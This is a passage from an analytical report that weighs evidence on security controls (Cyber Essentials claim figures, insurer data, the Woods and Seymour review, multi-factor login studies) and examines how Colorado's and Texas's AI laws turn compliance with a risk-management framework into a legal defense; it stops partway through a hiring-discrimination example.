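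Officials have published three different figures for how much less often certified organizations claim.

| Published | Reduction in claims | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | Certified small and medium-sized firms, with no comparison group described |
| 2023 | 80% | Certified organizations and uncertified ones with the same policy, using 2022 claims |
| 2024 | 92% | Organizations with and without certification, with no period or policy described |

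The 60% figure comes from an NCSC infographic (2022), and DSIT quotes the 80% figure from NCSC's 2023 annual review. The 92% figure appeared in September 2024 in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). Two months later, Anne W attributed it to the provider of the free insurance. Neither source gave the number of claims, the dates or the size of either group. The insurer may have repeated the 80% comparison with newer claims, but neither source confirms this.

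The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, was much more confident. In her October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she cited the 92% figure and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

The rapid rise in the figure is a reason for caution. If a group of uncertified organizations made 100 claims, a certified group of the same size would make 40 according to the first figure, 20 according to the second and 8 according to the third. Certified organizations can hardly have become five times safer relative to the rest in about two years, when the five controls stayed the same and only their detailed requirements changed. It is more likely that the method or the comparison group changed, or the number of claims may be very small.

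Small numbers of claims could easily produce swings this large. Suppose 10,000 certified organizations make eight claims in a year and a comparison group of 1,000 organizations makes two. The certified organizations' claim rate is then 60% lower. If the comparison group makes four claims, the rate is 80% lower, and if it makes ten, 92% lower.

Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches, because an organization may claim on a larger policy it holds elsewhere, or forget that it has the free cover it got by ticking a box. Because of the turnover limit, claims on the free policy provide no evidence about large organizations.

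### Careful firms and certificates

Even if the figure is accurate, certification might not have prevented any claims. As in the card industry's survey, the organizations that comply may have been more careful to begin with. This selection bias can produce a large gap by itself.

Suppose there are 2,000 certified firms and 2,000 uncertified ones. Each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim, and certification changes neither rate. If 1,900 of the certified firms are careful, the certified group makes 29 claims (19 from careful firms and 10 from careless ones). If only 600 of the uncertified firms are careful, that group makes 146. The certified group makes 80% fewer claims only because more of its firms are careful.

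Certified organizations differ from others in ways the scheme does not require. DSIT cites a 2023 survey in which 66% of businesses using Cyber Essentials had a formal incident response plan, compared with 18% of other businesses. Users surveyed for the evaluation also thought they would have adopted most of the controls without the scheme. When asked how fully they would have done so, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. They may be overstating this, but if they are right, certification made little difference to the controls they have in place.

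The comparison behind the 80% figure may also be biased in another way. The free policy comes with certification, so an uncertified organization with the same policy presumably bought it. Organizations that expect cyber incidents are more likely to buy insurance, which would raise the number of claims in the comparison group.

Other facts favor the scheme. About half of users certified mainly because a contract (35%) or a customer (17%) required it, and only 16% mainly to improve their security, so certificates do not go only to the most security-conscious organizations. Some uncertified organizations also have all five controls, which makes the gap between the two groups smaller than the effect of the controls. Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if careless firms claimed at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. So large a difference seems unlikely, so if the insurer counted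 correctly and compared similar policies, the controls probably prevented some of the claims.

As with the hospitals' compliance records, the explanation matters less to an insurer setting a premium than to a government deciding whether to require certification.

The insurer could remove much of the doubt by publishing the number of claims and policies in each group, broken down by year, size and industry. It could also follow the same organizations before and after certification. Organizations that certified because a customer set a deadline would be the most useful to follow, since they did not choose the timing.

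A lottery would be better still. The government has paid for 311 small organizations to obtain Plus. If more eligible organizations applied than it could fund, it could choose among them at random and compare the winners' insurance claims with the losers'. But 311 is too few, because at a claim rate of 1% a year they would make only about three claims a year even if the scheme did not reduce claims. With 1,000 in each group, a true 92% reduction would mean about one claim a year among the winners and ten among the losers, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

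### Confidence and incidents in the 2024 evaluation

The evaluation that DSIT published on the day of Clark's speech could have collected such data, but the researchers did not try to measure successful attacks because they reasoned that attacks are infrequent and that organizations may not want to disclose them. They surveyed 606 current or former users and 516 organizations that had never been certified, interviewed 33 of the users and wrote three case studies.

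Most of the results are therefore opinions. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. Asked whether they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack, 97% of users and 92% of never-certified organizations were confident, and the never-certified were more likely to be "very confident." The evaluation attributes this to likely overconfidence among organizations without the certificate. That may be correct, but if organizations can be overconfident about their protection, users' confidence is also weak evidence that the scheme works.

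The samples were also uneven. Certification firms forwarded the survey to their own customers, and nobody knows how many received it. The researchers telephoned 8,845 organizations to reach those that had never been certified, and got 491 responses.

Clark claimed that organizations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation's one question about incidents, only 8% of users had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

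The interviews are more persuasive, because some users described specific problems that certification had uncovered. About half of the interviewees said the process had revealed weaknesses. One large business found 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life and doubted that anyone would otherwise have been watching them.

The evaluation also covered 53 organizations that used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, but had never held Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. ISO 27001 belongs to one of the families of standards that Ohio's act accepts, so a company could apparently satisfy a framework accepted in Ohio without having all five controls on Britain's much shorter list.

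### Self-assessment and hands-on testing

The published claims figures do not separate the basic certificate from Plus, and no later government evaluation appears to have done so. IASME quotes St James's Place, which requires Plus across its network of partners, as reporting a fall of around 80% in security incidents. That figure is unrelated to the 80% insurance figure, and one company's before-and-after report cannot rule out other causes.

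Customers trust Plus more. Those that vet their suppliers estimated that a basic certificate cut the time they spent on vetting by 22%, and that Plus cut it by 32%. Some interviewees doubted that the self-assessment behind the basic certificate was rigorous enough. The experience of Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, gives that doubt some support. It found the basic certificate easy to get, but when it moved up to Plus, the assessment revealed problems that it had to fix.

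*Mind the security gap*, a study of how basic attacks might get past the controls, refers to high-profile cases in which attackers broke into organizations that held Cyber Essentials at the time. In such cases, an assessor may have accepted a wrong answer, the certificate may have covered only part of the organization, or the controls may not have been meant to stop that kind of attack.

Assessors could measure the first of these problems cheaply. Plus covers the same five controls as the basic certificate, so when an organization moves up to Plus, the hands-on test checks its earlier answers. If 30 of every 100 failed their first test, at least 30 would have had a gap that their self-assessment missed or that opened later. The rate among all organizations with the basic certificate would probably be higher, because those that expect to fail have little reason to pay for the test.

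## What insurers' and network data say predicts a breach

Even if the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials is right, it covers five controls together and doesn't show which of them matter most. Insurers and academics have also compared individual controls. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023), a review of 18 field studies of this kind, found that the best predictors of incidents were how much of a firm's network attackers could reach and how quickly the firm installed security updates.

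### The 18 studies and their ranking

Woods and Seymour included only studies whose data came from working systems exposed to real attackers, which excluded paper exercises such as the Cyber Essentials study of 200 flaws. Each study also had to test security controls, procedures or technologies, and link them to an outcome that mattered to the whole organization. The outcome rule excluded narrow technical results, such as whether an antivirus program recognizes a particular virus. Woods and Seymour applied it loosely, since several academic studies counted infected devices or abused websites, which may never cost a firm anything. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from academics.

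They extracted 128 variables from these studies, each with a coefficient describing its link to the outcome. They could not average the results because the studies used different measures and statistical methods. Instead, they grouped similar variables and looked for those that ranked near the top in several studies. The ranking therefore reflects how consistently a control did well, not how many breaches it prevents.

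Reducing the attack surface came first. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, such as internet-facing servers, remote logins and open ports (numbered channels through which programs accept connections). Firms reduce it by closing ports, removing unneeded software and "hardening" systems (replacing weak default settings with secure ones).

Patch cadence, the speed at which a firm installs security fixes, came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer patched were 3.69 times as likely to file one.

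Monitoring, control of administrator accounts and multi-factor login were also associated with fewer incidents, though the evidence was more limited or less consistent. Some of the most specific results compared products. At-Bay, another insurer, recorded claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, compared with 0.07% of firms that used Google's cloud email.

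### What the Marsh ratios compare

Much of the evidence on controls inside a firm comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh, the group's insurance broker, has its clients fill in a long security questionnaire. Analysts matched the answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each question, they calculated

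ratio = probability of an incident among firms that answered "no" ÷ probability among firms that answered "yes"

A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Control | Firms answering "yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that automatically enforce secure settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Privileged access: managing staff's administrator rights on their own computers | 35% | 2.92 |
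| Endpoint monitoring: software that watches laptops and servers for attacks | 82% | 2.23 |
| Patching: a target of seven days for high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 |
| Training: simulated phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Multi-factor login: "yes" to all three questions about it | Not given | 1.44 |

The analysts assessed each control without adjusting for the others. A firm that hardens its systems probably also patches quickly, so each ratio includes some of the benefit of other controls. Multiplying the ratios would count the same protection several times.

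The large ratio for hardening depends on the few firms that lacked it. Marsh McLennan put the overall incident rate at 9.6%. If that rate applies to the same respondents, about 40 of every 1,000 firms lacked hardening and about 18 of those had an incident (45%), compared with 78 of the 960 firms with hardening (8.1%). Six fewer incidents among the 40 would cut the ratio to about 3.7. The analysts published neither the number of respondents nor a margin of error.

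A high Marsh ratio also doesn't make a "yes" answer strong evidence that a firm is safe. Nearly every firm has hardening, so learning that a firm has it lowers the estimated chance of an incident only from 9.6% to 8.1%. By the same arithmetic, learning that a firm manages administrator rights lowers the estimate to about 4.3%. As evidence that a firm avoided an incident, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for hardening and 2.4 for administrator rights. A defendant would gain more from proving that it manages administrator rights, even though that control has a smaller Marsh ratio.

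A seven-day target for patching "critical" flaws had a ratio of 1.57, lower than the 2.19 for "high" flaws, even though "high" flaws are less severe. This is probably because 53% of firms had the target for critical flaws and only 24% had the one for high flaws, so the smaller group was unusually diligent. Firms reported their targets for both questions, and a firm can have a target it never meets. Outside scans, which other studies in the review used, come closer to measuring what firms do.

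### The multi-factor puzzle

Multi-factor login does far better in studies of individual accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service from April to September 2022. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.22%.

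Nobody knows the true number of compromised accounts, so the team borrowed a method from epidemiology. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious logins and confirmed 15,195 compromises without a second factor and 1,525 with one. The team then estimated what share of all compromises each count represented and scaled up, multiplying the first count by about 466 and the second by about 39. If both multipliers had been the same, the reduction would be about 90%.

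A separate check supports the higher figure. The second factor stopped 98.6% of attackers' attempts to use leaked passwords on 7,861 protected accounts. Apps on users' phones failed about 1% of the time, and text messages failed 1.66% of the time.

Yet in the Marsh data, multi-factor login had the weakest association of any control with a published ratio. Two of the three questions about it had ratios below 1, meaning that firms that required a second factor for administrator accounts, or for their most sensitive data, had incidents nearly a fifth more often than firms that didn't. Other controls may have done worse, because Marsh McLennan published only the ten highest ratios and those for multi-factor login.

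Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the protection is lost when a firm introduces multi-factor login unevenly. The account-level rates show how much this could matter. Consider a firm with 100 accounts, each at independent risk:

| Accounts with a second factor | Chance that attackers take over at least one in five months |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 95 of 100 | 5.6% |
| All 100 | 0.8% |

Leaving five accounts without a second factor makes a takeover seven times as likely, but the firm might still report on a questionnaire that it uses one. NetDiligence, whose advisory board of ransomware investigators met in early 2026, reported that attackers also routinely bypass a second factor when weaker backup methods remain switched on.

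Even if a firm uses multi-factor login everywhere, it can't stop attacks that don't need a stolen login. Suppose that 10% of firms without multi-factor login have an incident each year, and that stolen logins cause 30% of those incidents. If multi-factor login stopped 99% of the stolen-login incidents and none of the others, the rate would fall to 7.03%. Firms without it would then be 1.42 times as likely to have an incident as firms with it. So a control that stops nearly all stolen-login attacks could produce almost exactly the ratio that Marsh McLennan found.

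The sample may also understate the benefit. Woods and Seymour point out that Marsh's clients may be large firms that attract more capable attackers. Insurers were also refusing cover to firms without basic controls, so a firm that lacked multi-factor login and still got insurance may have been safer in other ways.

The Marsh ratio is therefore a poor reason to give up multi-factor login. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research center at Indiana University, lists 12 priority safeguards based on three sources whose methods the center trusted. Three of the 12 require multi-factor login.

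### Having a control and running it well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. A yes-or-no question groups a firm that monitors a quarter of its computers with one that monitors all of them, and a firm that answers alerts within minutes with one that never reads them. Firms that run the control poorly raise the incident rate of the "yes" group, so the control looks less effective than it is when run properly.

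The question also becomes less useful as more firms adopt the control. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of firms in Marsh's data with endpoint monitoring rose from 82% to 91% between 2023 and 2025. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, and multi-factor login became nearly universal.

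The broker therefore focused more on quality in its later research. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations under endpoint monitoring was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If these reductions compound, a firm that monitors every machine has a 27% lower chance than one that monitors a quarter of them. Among firms with multi-factor login, those whose method resisted phishing had a 9% lower chance than the rest. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that firms did better when they set endpoint software to block attacks and when they kept adjusting the rules that trigger alerts.

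At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in claims from 2025. Of the victims of Akira, that year's most active ransomware group, 60% had leading endpoint security software. The only victims that avoided full encryption of their files also had people watching the alerts around the clock.

The 60% figure covers only victims, so it doesn't show whether the software reduced the risk of an attack. If 60% of all policyholders had such software, firms with and without it were equally likely to be hit. If 80% had it, firms without it were about 2.7 times as likely to be hit. The finding about round-the-clock monitoring is more useful because it compares victims with one another. None of them avoided full encryption with software alone, although the finding doesn't show that monitoring always worked.

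A large randomized trial tested staff training more directly. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large health care organization over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction from training at 1.7%.

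HR Dive reported that about 75% of the employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and that a third closed it immediately. The organization could still have truthfully told an insurer that it trained its staff and tested them with simulated phishing. The trial measured responses to fake emails at one organization, so it doesn't show how training affects breaches. But it suggests that the Marsh ratio of 1.76 partly reflects other differences between firms that run phishing tests and firms that don't.

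These results support good process if "process" means work that staff repeat and complete, such as installing patches, correcting settings and following up alerts. They are evidence against treating a policy, a purchase or a course certificate as proof that the work was done. The NIST framework covers much of the same work, but a firm can follow the framework and record that the work isn't being done, as SolarWinds' scores showed.

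### Size and security effort at web hosts

Firms also differ in ways that no security team can change. Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, studied 1,259 companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers. They scanned 442,684 sites for 15 signs of security effort, such as up-to-date software, and combined these into four factors. They then counted how many of each host's sites appeared on lists of phishing and malware sites in the second half of 2016.

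Size alone, measured by the number of sites and internet addresses, explained 71% of the variation in these counts. Adding the four security factors raised the figure to 74% for malware and 76% for phishing. Woods and Seymour report the gain as 3%, which is right for malware but too low for phishing.

Security made a large difference between hosts of similar size, even though the gain was only three to five points. The model predicts that the worst tenth of hosts on web-application security, which mostly reflects patching, would have more than four times as many phishing sites as the best tenth. Suppose a host with 10,000 sites has 5 phishing sites if it is well run and 20 if badly run, while a host with a million sites has 500 or 2,000. Size then accounts for most of the variation in the counts, but bad management still quadruples the number of phishing sites at both hosts.

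An insurer needs to know a firm's size to set a premium, but a court judging due care should compare the firm with a prudent one of similar size. The fourfold difference therefore matters more to the court than the 71%.

Claims data show a similar pattern. In At-Bay's figures for 2025, firms with revenue between $100 million and $500 million had ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as firms with less than $25 million. But Adam Tyra, an At-Bay security chief, said in FF News' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026) that the biggest determinant of ransomware risk in 2025 was whether a firm used a particular network appliance, ahead of size, industry or security budget.

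Tyra could still be right if the appliance made an even larger difference. According to WindPress' *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware*, firms with a Cisco or Citrix VPN (a system for connecting to a company's network from outside) were nearly seven times as likely to suffer ransomware in 2024 as firms with no detectable VPN. But firms without one are probably smaller, so part of that gap may also come from size. In 2025 attackers turned mainly to a third brand, SonicWall, which a checklist banning the riskiest products of 2024 would have missed. A firm that kept track of its exposed equipment and patched it quickly would have been better protected in both years.

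Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues treated most of their 15 signs as evidence of effort, without assuming that each one stopped attacks. For example, a site owner who turns on a protective setting for cookies probably takes other precautions too. Such a sign is good evidence of care as long as nobody has a reason to fake it. If a state offered a safe harbor to any host that used the setting, careless hosts would turn it on as well, and it would no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

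### Signs of noncompliance and security flaws

Some evidence favors formal standards. *The State of Noncompliance in Cyber Risk Management*, by the research firm Cyentia and the ratings company RiskRecon, used outside scans of tens of thousands of organizations to look for signs of noncompliance with nine standards, including the payment card standard, ISO 27001 and the NIST framework. Organizations that failed more of the checks had more high-risk flaws per computer visible on the internet.

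The organizations that broke more of the rules also had weaker systems, which is evidence that compliance is more than paperwork. But the result is partly circular. The scans supplied both the signs of noncompliance and the flaws, so an unpatched server could count as both.

A firm with many software flaws may have few that criminals use, because attackers never exploit about 95% of known flaws, according to research that Woods and Seymour cite. RiskRecon (2023) compared its ratings with actual breach events, which were nine times less frequent at companies it rated A than at those it rated F. The difference is large, but it is between the two ends of the scale, and RiskRecon had a commercial interest in showing that its ratings work.

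For each standard, between 99.4% and 100% of the organizations had at least one finding that put them at risk of noncompliance. A pass-or-fail test that demanded perfection would have shown very little, because nearly every organization would have failed. The number of findings did separate good organizations from bad ones.

The NIST framework had the fewest signs of noncompliance, less than 5% of the density for SIG Lite 2020, a standard questionnaire for vetting suppliers. Cyentia suggests this may be because the framework is a guide and not a prescriptive checklist. An outside scan can find few violations of a document that leaves most choices to the firm, so a low count doesn't show that firms using the framework are more secure.

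### Confounding, self-reports and commercial interests

Most of these studies compare firms that chose a control with firms that didn't, so they share the selection bias that makes the Cyber Essentials figure hard to interpret. One result in the review shows this bias. Among ransomware victims, 69% of firms with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of firms without it. A second login factor doesn't restore locked files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in general and had better ways to recover.

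Marsh's 2025 result on rehearsals may have the same explanation. Firms that regularly practiced their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Marsh argues that planning encourages better security elsewhere. This is plausible, because a team rehearsing its response to an attack may discover an unprotected server. But a firm with enough time and staff for rehearsals can probably also patch quickly.

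Self-reports add further errors, because a firm may exaggerate its controls when it wants insurance or fail to notice its incidents. In *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, 18% of firms reported an incident in 2021. Large firms were significantly more likely to report one, but firms with no security measures were not significantly more or less likely to do so. Some of those firms may have had nobody looking for intruders, so their breaches may have gone unnoticed, as the hospital breaches did.

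Commercial interests affect what companies publish. All the researchers on the multi-factor study worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) claims that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, citing incidents that are twice as likely as five years ago. It then recommends Coalition's own "Active Insurance." The trend can't support the claim about tools and spending, because attackers also changed over those years and businesses might have fared worse without the tools.

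Woods and Seymour's top two controls are mostly routine chores that any IT team can do. Woods and Seymour find this reassuring because companies have little to gain from promoting such chores, but several of the industry studies came from companies that sell outside scans, which detect exposed systems and missing patches. Woods and Seymour also acknowledge that researchers study what is easy to measure. Controls inside the network may matter just as much but rarely get tested. Still, hardening also came first in Marsh's questionnaire, which didn't depend on scans.

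None of the 18 studies provided the kind of evidence that a randomized trial would. The phishing experiment came later and tested only one security control. An insurer could test round-the-clock monitoring by giving it free to randomly chosen applicants.

### Mandates and deadlines

The evidence doesn't quite support Woods and Seymour's conclusion that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. In a survey of Israeli firms that they cite, organizations with six basic controls, including two-factor login and up-to-date software, were much less likely to report an attack (42%, against 80%). The figures are self-reported, but they support a short list of controls. A weak association between "yes" answers and insurance claims also doesn't show that a requirement would fail if someone checked the controls' coverage.

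Woods and Seymour's objection to patching deadlines is more persuasive. A rule to patch every flaw within a set number of days would waste effort on the 95% that attackers never use. Limiting the rule to severe flaws would help less than it seems, because the usual severity score is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. They prefer public services that help firms choose which flaws to patch, such as the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A deadline tied to that catalog would be easier to justify and to check, although it would not protect the first victims of a newly exploited flaw.

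## AI laws that make a risk-management framework a defense: Colorado and Texas

Insurers can compare the security controls firms had with the claims they later made. No comparable data seem to show whether firms that follow an AI risk framework have safer or fairer systems. Legislators in Colorado and Texas nevertheless made following such a framework part of a legal defense. Colorado's legislature repealed its defense in 2026, before it took effect. The Texas defense has been in force since January 2026.

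### What the frameworks require

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Like the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, it is voluntary. It has 72 subcategories under four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and train staff.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
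- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, treat the most serious risks and plan for failures.

An organization that follows the framework produces policies, a description of each system's purpose and limits, test results and a record of decisions. One subcategory calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The organization chooses the tests and decides how much risk it will accept, because NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST advises organizations to stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but largely leaves them to decide which risks are unacceptable.

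In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers 12 kinds of risk and lists more than 200 suggested actions.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has stricter documentation requirements. An organization must write an AI policy, assess risks and how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, and have managers review the results. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out. An outside firm can then certify the organization, but the certificate covers its management system, not the performance of any AI product. For example, two certified employers could use the same hiring software and tolerate very different gaps between its results for men and women.

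Neither document sets a pass mark, because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be disastrous in software that looks for tumors. Without a pass mark, though, a court can learn that a company followed either document and still not know how well its system worked.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required the companies that build these systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." The term included unlawful differences in impact, so a company could breach the duty without intending to discriminate.

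A deployer such as an employer also had specific duties:

- run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and of the deployer's size, systems and data;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- review each system every year "to ensure" that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
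- tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions, and offer a chance to correct data and appeal;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the impact assessments if they met some further conditions.

A deployer that complied got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general, the act's only enforcer, could still win by proving that it had not. Read literally, the act required a company to show reasonable care to get the presumption, because the presumption depended on compliance with a section that began by imposing that duty. The legislature probably meant to require compliance only with the section's specific duties.

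Most of those duties required companies to produce documents. An impact assessment had to include "any metrics used" to evaluate performance, so a company that used no metrics did not have to include any. The annual review was more demanding because it concerned discrimination itself, although the act did not specify a test.

A company that had violated the act could still raise an affirmative defense by proving two things:

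1. It discovered and cured the violation because of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review.
2. It otherwise complied with a recognized risk-management framework.

The act listed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives for the risk-management program. But the defense's second condition joined them with "and," so a company apparently had to comply with the latest version of both or with another framework at least as strict as the act. It is also unclear what "compliance" with the NIST framework would mean, since its suggestions are voluntary.

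The requirement to cure was the best feature of Colorado's defense. A company had to find a real problem and correct it, which is some evidence of how the system performed, whereas Ohio's safe harbor can protect a company that has never fixed anything. The defense also gave companies a reason to look for problems, while lawyers for breached companies often discourage written findings. A company could give its risk records to the attorney general without losing attorney-client privilege.

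The presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued. The act gave individuals no new right to sue, but a rejected job applicant could still bring a claim under existing discrimination law. In that suit, the employer could offer its framework documents only as ordinary evidence.

### What Colorado's legislature changed

In August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) postponed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

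| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | Removed |
| Framework-based program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Removed |
| Protection for curing a violation | Defense for companies that found it themselves and followed a framework | Usually 60 days to cure after a notice, with no framework needed |
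| Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Yes | Kept, with new terms |

Colorado never implemented the 2024 act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so nobody knows how its defense would have worked. The state senate's minority leader, Lisa Frizell, blamed the act for driving technology businesses away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Her criticism is about the act's effect on business and doesn't bear on whether its duties would have reduced discrimination.

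The new act covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions. Deployers must notify people before using it and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. People can then have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not "default to the system output." These reviewer requirements are more concrete than most of the NIST framework, but compliance is hard to check from records, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or the software may usually be right.

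The attorney general must offer the 60-day cure period if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. That requirement expires in 2030. In October 2026 his department published draft regulations and said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the statement does not bind him. The Chamber asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules, or for the rules to include the policy. The objection is fair, since a company can't safely rely on a policy that the attorney general is free to change. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

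The new act states twice that compliance is not a defense to violations of other laws, so it provides no safe harbor from liability under them. Discrimination suits continue under existing state law, with fault divided between the developer and the deployer. Neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use AI frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. If so, a framework will be one piece of evidence among others in Colorado, much as it is at common law. However, the repeal weakened protection against discrimination. The 2024 act required employers to check their systems for discrimination every year, while the new act does not require them to count how many men and women their software selects.

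### Texas: intent, testing and internal review

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. A Texas Legislature analysis of the bill warned that AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but this ban does not cover inadvertent bias.

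As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act, who must first give a company 60 days to cure the violation, document the cure and change its internal policies where necessary. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with further daily penalties if the violation continues.

A company sued for these penalties is not liable if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

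- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework.

The framework therefore matters only to a company that relies on internal review, since a company that finds the problem by testing doesn't need one. Giving testing this priority is sensible because the security evidence supports work that staff carry out more than policies that describe it.

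The Texas defense does not expressly require the company to fix the violations it finds. Colorado's 2024 defense covered a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, while the Texas defense covers one that "discovers" it. A court might infer a duty to cure from the 60-day procedure, or conclude that the legislature left out "cures" on purpose.

The defense also fits the ban awkwardly, because a company should not need a test to learn what it intended. It makes more sense when one employee had the bad intent. If a recruiting manager secretly configures software to mark down applicants over 50 and the company's testers catch it, the defense protects the company because it tested. But few cases of biased software will involve an employee who secretly intended the bias.

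The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," and sets no conditions for it. But nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. An earlier and broader Texas bill imposed such a duty, so the presumption may be left over from that bill.

Another difficulty is that the defense refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can change the standard without a vote by the Texas legislature. Such changes can be political. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a publisher revises a security framework, but Texas gives no such period, although its "substantially complies" standard allows some departure from the latest version.

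### Comparison with Ohio's written-program defense

| Question | Ohio, data breaches | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose claims can it defeat? | Breach victims suing in tort | The attorney general's | The attorney general's |
| What is the alleged wrong? | Lack of reasonable security | Lack of reasonable care, or breach of a specific duty | Intent to discriminate, among other banned purposes |
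| What must the company have written? | A security program | A risk program and impact assessments for the presumption | Nothing, if it finds the violation by testing |
| How closely must it follow a framework? | "Reasonably conforms" | A program reasonable in light of one for the presumption; compliance for the defense | "Substantially complies," for internal review only |
| Must it find a problem? | No | Yes, for the defense | Yes |
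| Must it fix the problem? | No | Yes, for the defense | Not stated |
| Who has the burden? | The company | The company for the defense; the state to rebut the presumption | The state to rebut the presumption; probably the company for the defense |

Colorado required stronger evidence than Ohio but offered less protection. A Colorado company that found and fixed a biased system would still have faced lawsuits from the people it had rejected.

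### A hiring system with complete documents

Suppose an employer uses software to score 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply for similar jobs. The software advances 300 men and 150 women to interviews. The impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. With 2,000 applicants, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

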